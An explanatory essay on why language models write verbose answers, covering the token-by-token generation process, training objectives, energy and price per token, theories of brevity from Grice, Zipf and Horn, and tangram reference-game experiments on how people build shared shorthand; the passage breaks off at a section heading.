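# Verbosity in language models and the missing cost of words

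## How people and language models produce words, and what each extra word costs

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their output is verbose when it is longer than the reader needs. Three paragraphs in reply to a request for the capital of France are verbose, but a ten-page answer is not if the question needs ten pages. One possible explanation for verbosity is that every word takes a person time and effort, while the process that picks a model's words has no comparable burden built into it. It is unclear how much of the verbosity this explains, because the training that turns a model into an assistant can also reward length directly.

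The contrast is easiest to see when two partners talk about the same thing repeatedly. Psychologists study this with reference games, in which a speaker describes one picture among several so a listener can pick it out, and the same pictures often return over many rounds. In 1986, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs ran one with tangrams, ambiguous figures built from simple geometric pieces. One speaker first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but by the sixth round said only "the ice skater".

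Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, ran a similar game with GPT-5, an OpenAI model. Partners took turns describing ten tangrams, each of which appeared five times. Pairs of people went from 20 words per description to 6, while pairs of GPT-5 copies went from 58 to 56 and still described the shapes' geometry in detail in the last round. Jones and colleagues suggest that people economise because everything they do has metabolic and opportunity costs, while a model has no built-in incentive to be concise. This is an interpretation, since the experiment did not vary the cost of a word.

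### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in units called tokens. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* puts the average for OpenAI's models at 0.75 words per token, so 100 words come to about 133 tokens. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. The software around it draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, in one pass of computation, but needs a separate pass for each token of the answer because each step depends on the ones before it.

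One token in the vocabulary, the stop token, marks the end of an answer. The software halts when the model generates this token or when the answer reaches a preset maximum length. For Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, that maximum is 128,000 tokens, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). Fatigue and boredom don't affect when the model stops. When Vellaisamy and colleagues needed answers of an exact length for their energy measurements, they disabled the stop token. Their models then generated as many tokens as the test required, up to about 8,000, in reply to prompts of random tokens.

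Length is therefore a by-product of many small predictions. Write $h_t$ for the probability of the stop token at step $t$. The chance that an answer runs past step $t$ is

$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t).$$

If the stop probability $h$ were the same at every step, the average answer would last $1/h$ steps, which is 50 steps when $h$ is 0.02 and 500 when it is 0.002. In practice, $h$ is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and rises at points where that kind of answer usually ends. Still, small changes in $h$ can greatly change the length of an answer, and training is the place to look for those changes.

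A model's context window is the text it can take in at once, and it holds the instructions, the conversation and the answer so far. For Fable 5.2 it is a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. While the model generates, the server keeps intermediate results for all the earlier tokens, and the model draws on them at every step. People have another reason to shorten a description, because they have to remember it to reuse it. A two-word label is much easier to remember than a 58-word description. The stored results remove this pressure for models. Jones and colleagues point out that the architecture behind current models lets them attend to any previous token, potentially with error-free recall. Models do lose track of details in long contexts, but repeating in full a description from a few hundred words back takes no more recall than shortening it.

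### Where length enters training

Developers begin with pretraining. They feed the model a very large body of text and adjust it to give higher probability to each token that actually came next. For a text of $N$ tokens they minimise

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A longer text adds more terms to this sum, but the sum doesn't penalize the model for length, because the writer fixed $N$ and nothing the model does in training can change it. Developers usually mark the end of each document with a special token, which the model learns to predict like any other. Its loss increases if it gives that token too little probability where the writer stopped or too much where the writer went on.

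Language models can still pick up some human brevity from their training text. The people who wrote that text spent effort, and sometimes money, on each word, and a model that imitates them also imitates the lengths they settled on. A model trained only on telegrams will write telegrams. But the model learns only the pattern in the text, without the constraints that produced it, and the pattern will be weak wherever the writers had reason to be thorough, as in articles and manuals for strangers.

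Ordinary sampling adds no penalty for length. Chatbot software draws one token at a time and never compares a long answer with a short one. A program that instead searched for the single most probable answer would tend to choose short ones, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and each extra number below one makes that product smaller. Felix Stahlberg and Bill Byrne showed in 2019 that a translation model gave its highest score to an empty translation for more than half of their test sentences.

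Post-training, the stage that shapes the model into an assistant or problem solver, is different. Now the model generates whole answers, a reward scores them, and the developers adjust the model towards those that score well. In preference training the reward reflects which answers human or machine judges prefer. In verifiable-reward training a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a number or running a piece of code. Length is now something the training can act on. A general form of the objective is

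$$\text{average of } R(y) - \lambda N(y),$$

where $R(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, $N(y)$ its length in tokens and $\lambda$ the price of a token. Unless developers add a length penalty, $\lambda$ is zero. An answer ten times as long then wins if it scores even slightly better.

Human judges are also readers, and they can mark down a reply for padding. A reader's effort could therefore influence the model even with $\lambda$ at zero. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest that if people prefer replies that follow the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which call for enough information and no more, human feedback could teach models to follow them too. That depends on what judges reward, and *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that they often reward length.

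### What a word costs a person

People speak much faster than they type. *Speech Rates in British English* (Tauroza and Allison, 1990) measured about 210 words a minute in conversation and 160 in radio monologues. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2018) found that 168,000 volunteers typed an average of 52 words a minute. On phones, the average was 36 in a 2019 study of 37,000 people by Palin and colleagues. People in both typing studies copied out sentences, and composing an explanation is slower because it also takes time to decide what to say.

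Deciding what to say is one of eleven costs that Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out in *Grounding in Communication* (1991). By grounding they mean the work partners do to make sure they have understood each other. Two of the costs fall on the speaker: formulating an utterance, and producing it by voice, pen or keyboard. The addressee bears the costs of receiving it and of understanding it. Both partners bear the remaining seven:

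- starting up a conversation
- delay, when one partner pauses to plan and the other may misread the silence
- asynchrony, when the medium makes it hard to time a remark to what the partner is doing
- changing speakers
- displaying or pointing to the thing under discussion
- faults, that is, making mistakes
- repairing them

These costs depend on the medium. Typing takes more effort than speaking, and a long pause is awkward on the telephone but harmless in a letter. A misunderstanding is easy to clear up face to face, where a listener can break in after three words, but by post it may take another exchange of letters. People adjust to these differences, so a letter-writer has good reason to spell out things that a speaker across the table would leave until somebody asked.

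Under this scheme, a chatbot is a lopsided medium. The user still has to read, and still types at about 52 words a minute, but the chatbot's text takes no human effort to produce. Repair falls mostly on the user, who has to notice that an answer missed the point and type another message. The scheme therefore gives a chatbot's designers some reason to favour full answers, because extra text can save the user a follow-up question, provided that reading it takes less effort than asking.

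Marc Brysbaert pooled 190 studies for *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) and arrived at 238 words a minute for adults silently reading English non-fiction. At that rate a word takes about a quarter of a second. Suppose an answer could include $w$ additional words, and the user will turn out to need them with probability $p$. Including them costs $0.25w$ seconds of reading every time. Leaving them out costs nothing if they aren't needed. If they are, the user types a follow-up, which at 15 words takes about 17 seconds, and then reads the $w$ words anyway. The longer answer saves time only if

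$$p > \frac{0.25w}{17 + 0.25w}.$$

The threshold is a little over 40 per cent for 50 extra words and about 87 per cent for 450. The model is crude. Readers skim, and a follow-up also takes some waiting and the effort of knowing what to ask, all of which lowers the threshold. Still, short additions are fairly easy to justify, while long ones are worth including only when the reader will almost certainly want them.

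### What a token costs the operator and the customer

Generating each token still takes computation. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for every parameter (adjustable number) it uses at that step. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs around 200 billion operations per token.

Moving data around the chip matters as well, and Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, describe how. The data a chip has to read for one token comes to about

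$$\frac{M}{B} + K\bar{L},$$

where $M$ is the size of the model in bytes, $B$ the number of requests the chip is serving together, $K$ the stored data per earlier token and $\bar{L}$ the average number of earlier tokens. Requests in the same batch share the first term, so it shrinks as more users come on. Each request bears the second term alone, and it grows with the conversation. Adding it up over an answer of $N$ tokens that starts after $L_0$ tokens of earlier text gives roughly $K(NL_0 + N^2/2)$. Very long answers thus cost somewhat more than their length alone would suggest.

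For short answers, the average energy per token is well above the energy needed to add one more token. Vellaisamy and colleagues split the energy of a request into a fixed part, for processing the prompt and setting up, and a part that grows by the same amount with each token generated. They ran a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on 16 requests at a time with prompts of about 4,000 tokens. Lengthening the answers from 10 tokens to 512 cut the energy per token from 7.46 joules to 0.72, but raised the energy for the whole batch from 1,190 joules to 5,930. These figures imply that each additional token in an answer used about 0.6 joules. An operator who tracks only energy per token will therefore see longer answers as more efficient, even though each one uses more electricity.

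In *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), Chung, Wu and colleagues measured the energy use of 46 generative models, including language models, on Nvidia's data-centre chips. In text conversation, the language models' answers averaged 717 tokens and 184 joules. On problem-solving tasks, where the models first generate a long stretch of reasoning, the averages were 6,988 tokens and 4,625 joules. Energy use was 25 times higher partly because the outputs were longer and partly because each token took more energy. Long texts fill the chip's memory, so it can process fewer requests at once. Qwen 3 32B, which can work in both modes, used 0.151 joules per token in conversation and 0.312 in problem solving, each at the largest batch that would fit.

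These are open models, and the figures cover only the graphics chips, which account for between half and 70 per cent of a data centre's power. Estimates for the largest commercial models are higher. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours per query, or about 1,100 joules, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60. Adolf (2026), in *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre*, cites similar company figures of 0.24 watt-hours for a median Gemini text prompt and 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that long reasoning and work by agents raise the figure more than tenfold. If a tenth of all requests required long reasoning, total consumption could more than double.

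Outsiders cannot check much of this against particular commercial models. Heatmap's *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) notes that no AI company has published how much energy one of its models uses compared with another. Prices are only a rough guide to energy use. The Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory company that estimates the consumption of closed models, found that the cheaper model used more energy in about one in five comparisons.

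Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at 8 dollars per million input tokens and 40 dollars per million output tokens, with double rates for a faster mode. The previous version cost 10 and 50 dollars (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). An output token therefore costs five times as much as an input token. Customers also pay for an answer again on every later turn, because everything in a conversation becomes input for the next turn. At these rates, and without the discount for text that the provider has cached, rereading an answer over five more turns costs as much as writing it.

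Who pays for extra words depends on the contract. A company that builds on the model pays per token, so every superfluous paragraph adds to its bill. Someone on a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra, and the model's operator absorbs the cost. An operator can therefore gain or lose from long answers, since they bring in revenue where it sells tokens and use up capacity where it sells subscriptions.

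### A 50-word answer and a 500-word answer

The table compares the same answer at two lengths, 50 words and 500 words, which are about 67 and 667 tokens at 0.75 words per token. It uses the monologue rate for speech, the desktop rate for typing, Qwen 3 32B's figure for energy, and Fable 5.2's price and speed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured that speed at 98 tokens a second, according to TrustList.

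| Who or what | Rate | 50 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person speaking | 160 words a minute | 19 seconds | 3 min 8 s |
| Person typing | 52 words a minute | 58 seconds | 9 min 37 s |
| Model generating | 98 tokens a second | 0.7 seconds | 6.8 seconds |
| Electricity for the chips | 0.151 joules a token | 10 joules | 101 joules |
| Customer | 40 dollars per million tokens | 0.27 cents | 2.7 cents |
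| Reader | 238 words a minute | 13 seconds | 2 min 6 s |

The energy row is the least certain. It applies one average to both lengths, although part of the energy for each request is fixed, so the short answer uses more than a tenth as much as the long one. For a frontier model, the 500-word figure may be closer to a thousand joules than a hundred. The price row leaves out the prompt and any reasoning the model generates before the visible answer, which can easily be longer than the answer. Even a tenfold error in either row would leave the amounts small. Borisov and colleagues compare the energy wasted on tens of needless tokens to running an LED bulb for a few seconds, which is negligible for one answer but adds up over billions. Niu and colleagues cite Google's figure of more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month processed across its products in May 2026.

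A person reading steadily covers about 14,300 words in an hour, and generating those words costs 76 cents at Fable 5.2's price. If the reader's time is worth more than 76 cents an hour, the time spent reading the visible answer is worth more than the customer pays for its tokens.

A person who talks for three minutes uses as much of their own time as of the listener's. Typing 500 words takes a person more than four times as long as reading them takes someone else. People who ramble therefore lose at least as much time as each listener or reader does. Fable 5.2 generates 500 words in about a nineteenth of the time they take to read, and only the operator and the waiting user lose that time. The limit that writing time used to place on length has mostly gone, while reading takes as long as before.

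Generating a token takes electricity and chip time, which somebody pays for, and reading it takes attention. But the pretraining objective and the sampling rule don't account for any of this, and the post-training reward does only if developers include it or judges mark answers down for wasting their time. By default, then, the process that decides whether to stop or continue applies no penalty for another token. Extra words are only "nearly costless" because models pick up traces of brevity by imitating people, for whom each extra word took effort.

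## Theories of why speakers are brief

Speakers may keep an utterance short to spare themselves the work of producing words, or to spare the listener the work of taking them in. If producing words takes no effort, the listener's work stays the same. The two motives are hard to tell apart in ordinary talk because a speaker who stops early saves time for both people. Theories of conversation tend to emphasize one motive over the other, so they disagree about how long a speaker would go on if speaking took no effort.

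### Grice's maxims

Paul Grice treated conversation as a joint activity, like two people mending a car. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that speakers follow a cooperative principle: at each stage they contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. Under it he placed maxims of quantity, quality, relation and manner. Quality asks for truth and evidence, and relation asks for relevance. The other two govern length:

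- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Manner: be clear, which includes being brief and orderly and avoiding obscurity and ambiguity.

Grice's maxim of quantity limits how much information a speaker gives, while his maxim of manner limits how many words the speaker uses to give it. If somebody asks for the capital of France, a reply that adds the city's population and history breaks the maxim of quantity, and a reply that takes forty words to say only "Paris" breaks the maxim of manner.

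Grice had doubts about the rule against giving too much information, which people often break by mentioning details the listener doesn't need. He thought that saying too much might only waste time, rather than be a failure to cooperate. But he noted that extra information can raise side issues, and that listeners may look for a point in it that isn't there. He also suspected that the maxim of relation already rules it out. These considerations all concern the listener or the purpose of the talk, not the effort of speaking.

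The maxims also explain how listeners understand more than a speaker says, which Grice called implicature. A listener who notices a breach assumes that the speaker is still cooperating and looks for a belief that would explain the breach. In one of his examples, a reviewer writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds" closely matching the score of "Home sweet home", instead of writing that she sang it. Readers wonder why the reviewer avoided the word "sang" and conclude that the singing was dreadful.

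Saying too much also invites inferences. For example, a speaker who is asked whether something is true might say yes, add that it is certain, and list the evidence. If the extra information seems unintended, the listener may doubt that the speaker is so sure, but if it seems deliberate, it suggests that the matter is controversial.

These inferences work only if the speaker could easily have been brief and so must have had a reason not to be. When a speaker is always long-winded, the listener learns very little from the length of any one answer. A chatbot that habitually writes long answers can therefore waste readers' time and remove a signal they would otherwise use.

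### Economies of speaker and hearer

A generation before Grice, George Kingsley Zipf explained language in terms of effort in *Human Behavior and the Principle of Least Effort* (1949). He described two opposed forces that shape vocabulary. The speaker's economy pushes it toward a single word that carries every meaning, so that speakers never have to search for the right one. The auditor's economy pushes it toward a separate word for each meaning, which would save listeners from guessing. Real vocabularies fall somewhere between. Zipf also observed that frequent words tend to be short.

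Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, report an objection to this picture, which is that a one-word language wouldn't save effort because speakers would have to keep clearing up confusion. They prefer to describe the trade-off as between clarity and ease. Pilots, for instance, say "Alpha" and "Bravo" instead of the letters' names, accepting longer words so that a listener can make them out over a noisy radio.

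They also show why a clear message can be short. Write $H(M)$ for a listener's uncertainty about the intended meaning, in bits, and $H(M \mid C)$ for the uncertainty that remains once the listener knows the context. Whenever the context is informative,

$$H(M) > H(M \mid C).$$

A listener needs three bits of information to pick one of eight equally likely pictures, but only one bit if the conversation has already ruled out six of them. An efficient speaker conveys only that one bit, so the message looks ambiguous to anyone who missed the conversation. This argument holds only if the partners have similar expectations and can easily use the context.

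*How Efficiency Shapes Human Language* (Gibson, Futrell and colleagues) reviews evidence from several languages that a word's predictability in context is a better guide to its length than its overall frequency. It also cites an experiment in which people chose "chimp" over "chimpanzee" more often when the context made the word predictable. Meylan and Griffiths (2024) broadened the measure of effort from a word's length to how common its sound sequences are, and found that Zipf's relation between length and frequency is a special case of a more general one.

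In *Economy and Redundancy in a Dualistic Model of Natural Language*, the linguist Laurence Horn applies Zipf's forces to whole utterances. He sets truthfulness aside and reduces the rest of Grice's maxims to two principles that limit each other. Speakers should say as much as they can, for the hearer's benefit (the Q principle), but no more than they must, to save themselves effort (the R principle). The R principle covers "be brief", the rule against over-informing, and relevance.

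One of his examples comes from emails that the linguist Ellen Prince sent him while she was having a house built in Philadelphia. At first, "the house" meant the one she lived in. Once building had begun, she called the one under construction "the new house". After she moved, the new one became "the house" and her former home "the old house". She used the shortest name for whichever house she would most often have in mind.

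Horn also describes a division of labour between short and long expressions. Speakers tend to use the short, standard form for the typical meaning and the longer one for the remaining meanings. "Black Bart killed the sheriff" suggests a shooting, while "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die" suggests a less direct method. As with Miss X, the extra words convey something because the speaker made an extra effort to use them.

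According to Piantadosi and colleagues, Stephen Levinson argued in 2000 that articulation is the main bottleneck in human language and that inference takes little effort. It is therefore more efficient to say little and let the listener work out the rest. In *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics* (2024), Levinson still describes pragmatic strategies as tricks for getting round slow speech "by meaning more than you say".

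### Sparing oneself and sparing the listener

Levshina, in *Communicative Efficiency*, divides the costs of communication mainly into effort and time. Effort includes articulation or writing, and the mental processing that both partners do. Dropping a useless word reduces all of these, but a short form can move work from the speaker to the listener. In Levshina's example, a Berliner giving directions to a tourist saves a few syllables by saying "Alex" instead of "Alexanderplatz", but the tourist probably won't understand. Using fewer words always saves the speaker effort, whereas some intermediate length is best for the listener.

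A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a message has $n$ words, each of which costs the writer $a$ seconds and the reader $b$ seconds. Suppose also that the time lost to misunderstandings averages $K/n$ seconds, so that it falls as the message gets longer. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed that partners minimise their combined effort, which here is

$$(a+b)\,n + \frac{K}{n}, \qquad \text{smallest at } n = \sqrt{\frac{K}{a+b}}.$$

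At average speeds, a word takes about 1.15 seconds to type ($a$) and about 0.25 seconds to read ($b$). Setting $a$ to zero makes the best message about 2.4 times as long. The exact factor depends on the assumption that the risk of misunderstanding falls as $K/n$, but there is still a best length unless the writer also ignores $b$. In that case, every additional word reduces the risk of misunderstanding and adds no time that the writer counts.

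How much speakers consider their listeners is debatable. Piantadosi and colleagues describe experiments by Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers (2005) in which speakers said "small bat" when a large bat was also in view. They were much less likely to say "baseball bat" when the other picture showed the animal, even though plain "bat" was ambiguous there too. Other studies they cite looked at optional words, such as "who were" in "the astronauts who were selected". Speakers included these no more often, or only slightly more often, when leaving them out could briefly mislead a listener. Piantadosi and colleagues think context usually resolves such ambiguities, so avoiding them is hardly worth the effort. One would also expect these findings if speakers mostly served their own needs.

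### The rational speech act model

Grice and Horn describe considerations that can conflict, but don't specify how to weigh them. Bergen, Levy and Goodman argue in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference* (2016) that a mathematical model can settle such conflicts, including those between Horn's Q and R. The best-known model of this kind is the rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. It begins with a literal listener, who rules out any meaning that would make the utterance false. A speaker chooses words with this listener in mind, and a pragmatic listener then reasons about the speaker's choice.

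The model expresses Grice's reasoning about quantity as probabilities. Suppose there are two faces, one with glasses and one with glasses and a hat, and the speaker can say only "glasses" or "hat". On hearing "glasses", the literal listener gives each face a probability of one half. But a speaker who meant the face with the hat could have said "hat", which leaves no doubt. In the simplest version of the model, that speaker says "glasses" only a third of the time, while a speaker who means the other face always says "glasses". The pragmatic listener therefore gives the face without a hat a probability of $1/(1+1/3)$, or 75 per cent.

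In a common version, the probability that a speaker with meaning $m$ chooses utterance $u$ is

$$P(u \mid m) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L(m \mid u) - c\,n(u)]\big).$$

Here $L(m \mid u)$ is the probability that the listener recovers the meaning, $n(u)$ is the number of words, and $c$ is the cost of each word. The quantity in square brackets is the utterance's score, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably the speaker picks the utterance with the best score. At $\alpha = 0$ the speaker chooses at random, and at very high values the speaker nearly always picks the best-scoring utterance.

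Suppose a speaker can describe a tangram in 20 words or use a 2-word label. The listener understands the description 95 per cent of the time. The listener understands the label 50 per cent of the time at first, and 93 per cent of the time once the two have some shared history. The scores are as follows.

| Stage | Cost per word | 20-word description | 2-word label |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.02 | −0.45 | −0.73 |
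| After shared history | 0.02 | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| At first | 0 | −0.05 | −0.69 |
| After shared history | 0 | −0.05 | −0.07 |

With a penalty of 0.02 per word, the speaker will accept roughly a 2 per cent smaller chance of success to save one word. The 20-word description scores higher at first ($\log 0.95 - 20 \times 0.02 = -0.45$), but the two-word label scores higher later ($\log 0.93 - 2 \times 0.02 = -0.11$). Without the penalty, the description scores higher both times.

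The speaker prefers the description at the start if $c$ is below about 0.036, but still prefers it at the end only if $c$ is below about 0.0012. The speaker therefore switches from the description to the label at any cost between these values, not just near 0.02. Even a slight cost per word is enough to make the speaker adopt a shorthand. The formula is the same whether $c$ stands for the speaker's own effort or the speaker's concern about the listener's.

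When words have zero cost, the description's final lead is very small. With $\alpha = 5$, the speaker chooses the description 96 per cent of the time at first but only 53 per cent after shared history. The speaker is then nearly indifferent, and would stick to the description only if $\alpha$ were very high. However, this calculation allows for just two utterances. There are vastly more ways to describe a tangram in 20 words than in 2, and if each has a similar score, the long descriptions together will receive most of the probability.

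The result also depends on the 95 and 93 per cent figures. Grice thought surplus information might confuse the listener. If a long description does, the label can be the better choice even when there is no penalty for extra words.

### Why good speakers sometimes add words

Brevity doesn't always help the listener. According to the theory of uniform information density, speakers try to convey information at a roughly constant rate. The information in a word is $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is its probability in context, so a surprising word carries more than a predictable one. Speakers can use optional words to spread surprising information over more of the sentence.

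English speakers can omit "that" from "She believes that you are here". Suppose that after some other verb, a clause of this kind has a probability of 1 in 16, and "you" then has a probability of 1 in 8 as its first word. The start of the clause conveys 4 bits of information and the choice of "you" another 3. If the speaker omits "that", "you" conveys all 7 bits, whereas including it leaves 4 bits to "that" and 3 to "you", ignoring the information in the choice to use "that" at all.

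Including "that" keeps the total information the same but lowers the peak, which helps the listener if difficulty rises faster than information. If difficulty rises with the square of information, for example, "that" reduces it from 49 units to 25. After "believes", where a clause might have a probability of one half, "that" would reduce the difficulty only from 16 to 10. Good speakers should therefore include "that" more often when the clause is unexpected, and Florian Jaeger found this pattern in spontaneous speech in 2010.

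The theory gives speakers a reason to use more words in some places and fewer in others. It counts against padding if the constant rate is close to the most that a listener can absorb, because predictable words waste the listener's capacity. But if the rate only has to be steady, text that conveys little information per word throughout also satisfies the theory.

### Communication costs in a game

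The rational speech act model assumes a rule for how speakers choose what to say. Suzuki (2025), in *Communication frictions and equilibrium pragmatics*, instead asks which ways of using language would best serve two players in a game. The sender knows the true state of the world and describes it by combining simple statements. Both players receive a reward $v$ if the receiver identifies the state, and both lose the same amount, which rises with the number of statements. With probability $\lambda$ the receiver is naive, taking the words literally and picking the most likely state consistent with them. Otherwise the receiver is rational and knows how the sender uses each description.

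In Suzuki's example, a man called Mike may be a game theorist, a poet, both, or neither. Each trait is uncommon. The briefest strategy that never misleads anyone is to mention only what is unusual. If Mike is only a poet, the sender says "Mike is a poet", and the receiver infers that he isn't a game theorist, because the sender would have mentioned it. The sender mentions both traits if Mike has both, and says nothing if he has neither.

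An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither player could improve on alone, and an efficient one gives the players the highest expected payoff. When communication costs nothing, Suzuki proves that one efficient equilibrium has the sender describe every state in full. When costs are positive, the sender uses natural shorthand of the kind in the example in every efficient equilibrium, provided that

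$$\hat{c}(N) - \hat{c}(1) < \lambda v,$$

where $\hat{c}(k)$ is the cost of a description with $k$ statements and $N$ the number needed to describe a state in full. The extra cost of a full description over a single statement must be less than the expected loss from misleading a naive receiver. Suzuki also assumes that even the longest description costs less than half the reward.

Suppose the reward is 1 and each statement costs 0.02. With two statements, the condition holds if more than 2 per cent of receivers are naive. If fewer are, using a sentence against its literal meaning gives a higher payoff. Nobody needs the sentence "Mike is not a game theorist", since silence already covers the case where he is neither, so the sender can use it to mean that he is both. This saves a statement each time and misleads only the few naive receivers. If no receivers are naive, some efficient equilibria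 contradict literal meaning however small the cost.

Suzuki suggests that naive receivers may be rare in routine communication, where people already know how to interpret most descriptions, and more common when receivers are busy. So long-standing partners can use expressions that an outsider would misread, while someone writing for strangers has to stay closer to the literal meaning.

### A speaker without production costs

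On Grice's account, how much a speaker should say does not depend on how much effort speaking takes, just as a tireless helper should still hand over four screws when the job needs four. But Grice based his maxims on what is reasonable for people who care about the goals of conversation, which gives a program no reason to follow them. Programmers used to write the maxims into software as explicit rules. *The Gricean Maxims in NLP* (Krause and Vossen, 2024) describes how Ehud Reiter did this in 1990 for software that refers to objects, including a rule for brevity and a rule against unnecessary components. A language model has to learn any such preference in training.

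Grice also left open how much information speakers should give when they don't know what it is for. He compared information to money, which people often give without knowing how the recipient will use it, and thought that speakers should include a detail if it lets the hearer answer many likely questions. A chatbot usually doesn't know how its answer will be used, so Grice's maxims may require some of its extra length.

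Zipf's and Horn's theories predict longer utterances when speaking takes no effort, because in both the speaker's effort is the main thing that keeps utterances short. In an experiment by Chaabouni and colleagues (2019), simulated agents with no penalty on length gave their longest messages to the most frequent meanings. Horn's speaker would still have to be relevant, but the principle that protects the hearer sets only a minimum amount of information, so it doesn't account for a hearer who is tired of reading. Levinson's argument also predicts text that spells things out, since hinting no longer saves the speaker effort. With a chatbot the reader is the bottleneck, but this shortens the text only if something makes the model's output depend on the reader's time.

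Models with an explicit cost term distinguish between starting long and staying long. If producing words has no cost, a considerate writer should write more than a person would, but should still cut back as misunderstandings become rarer. In the formula for combined effort, a fall in $K$ shortens the best message by the same proportion whether or not production has a cost. In the tangram game of Jones and colleagues, people cut their descriptions by 70 per cent. The same cut would have taken GPT-5 from 58 words to about 17, but its descriptions barely got shorter. A missing production cost could explain why they started long. They would stay long only if the reader's time also had almost no weight, or if the model had some other reason to keep the details.

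Suzuki's game doesn't separate these costs, because both players always bear the same cost. When that cost is zero, a full description and a short one that every receiver understands have the same payoff. The sender then has no efficiency reason to prefer either, and the choice depends on habit or, for a language model, on training.

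## Experiments on how people build a shared shorthand

Reference games show how many words two people need to pick out the same thing, first as strangers to it and later with some shared history. The pictures should have no obvious names, because nobody needs a new shorthand for a zebra. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A speaker and a listener sit on either side of a screen. Each has the same twelve figures, laid out in a different order.
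2. The speaker describes the figures one by one, and the listener finds each and puts it in the matching position. Both can talk as much as they like.
3. The experimenter compares the two layouts and tells the players about any mistakes.
4. The experimenter shuffles the figures, and the pair plays again in the same roles.

Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer ran an early version of these experiments in 1964 and found that people's phrases for a figure got shorter the more often they referred to it. For example, an "upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" became "martini".

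The standard account of reference at the time could not easily explain this. Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, describe the psychologist David Olson's view that a speaker, acting alone and in one step, chooses a description just sufficient to single out one object from the alternatives. If a small circle sits among other small shapes and larger circles, the speaker has to say "the small circle". On this view, the length of a description depends on the pictures in front of the players, which don't change between rounds.

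### From 41 words to 8

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had eight pairs of Stanford students play six rounds with twelve tangrams. Speakers used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, with the steepest drop after the first round. Speakers' turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. Pairs misplaced only 2 per cent of the figures. At a conversational 210 words a minute, the speaker would have talked for about 2 minutes 20 seconds in the first round and 27 seconds in the last.

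Word counts also fell within each round, since there were fewer figures left to confuse. In the first round, speakers used 4.6 fewer words for each successive figure in the row. By the sixth round, the drop was only 0.4 words per figure, because the pairs had settled on labels that identified a figure whichever others were left. If speakers had only been ruling out the remaining alternatives, the drop should have stayed as large.

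Speakers and listeners spent much of their early talk negotiating. In the simplest exchange, the speaker named a figure and the listener accepted it at once. The table shows the percentage of all placed figures for which this happened and the percentage for which listeners asked for more.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener accepted at once | 18 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 88 | 84 |
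| Listener asked for more detail | 36 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Listener offered a detail to confirm | 37 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

At first, speakers often gave both a resemblance ("sort of like an angel flying away") and geometric details, such as a diamond on top of a column. By the last round, 77 per cent of references used only a resemblance. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs suggest that two people can agree more easily on a single concept such as "angel" than on a list of parts.

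### Which words disappear

Eight pairs are too few for a close study of wording. In *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019) analysed 83 pairs who played online by text chat. The software showed the speaker one target at a time, and each of the twelve tangrams was the target once per round for six rounds. After every choice, the speaker saw which figure the listener had clicked, and the listener saw the right answer.

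Between the first and last rounds, speakers dropped 94 per cent of their pronouns, 93 per cent of their conjunctions and 91 per cent of their determiners, such as "the" and "a", but only 59 per cent of their nouns. They tended to drop whole phrases, such as "with a diamond on top", including the small words in them, rather than use a telegraphic style, which keeps the content and leaves out the grammar. Hawkins and colleagues inferred this from how closely the dropped words were connected in the structure of the sentence. The average distance between them was 2.77 links, compared with 2.90 to 2.99 for deleting words at random and 3.03 to 3.08 for deleting function words first.

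The words that survived were mostly those that distinguished one figure from the others. A speaker who uses "person" for eight of the tangrams and "rabbit" for one will probably keep "rabbit". The most distinctive word in a first description reappeared in the last round 24 to 31 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 to 6.6 per cent for a word picked at random. Different pairs still settled on different labels for the same figure, such as "ghost", "flying" or "angel", and the labels grew less alike between pairs as the game went on. *Lexical entrainment in spontaneous dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports the same pattern for everyday objects, with word choice varying a great deal between conversations but little within one.

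### Why the label depends on the listener

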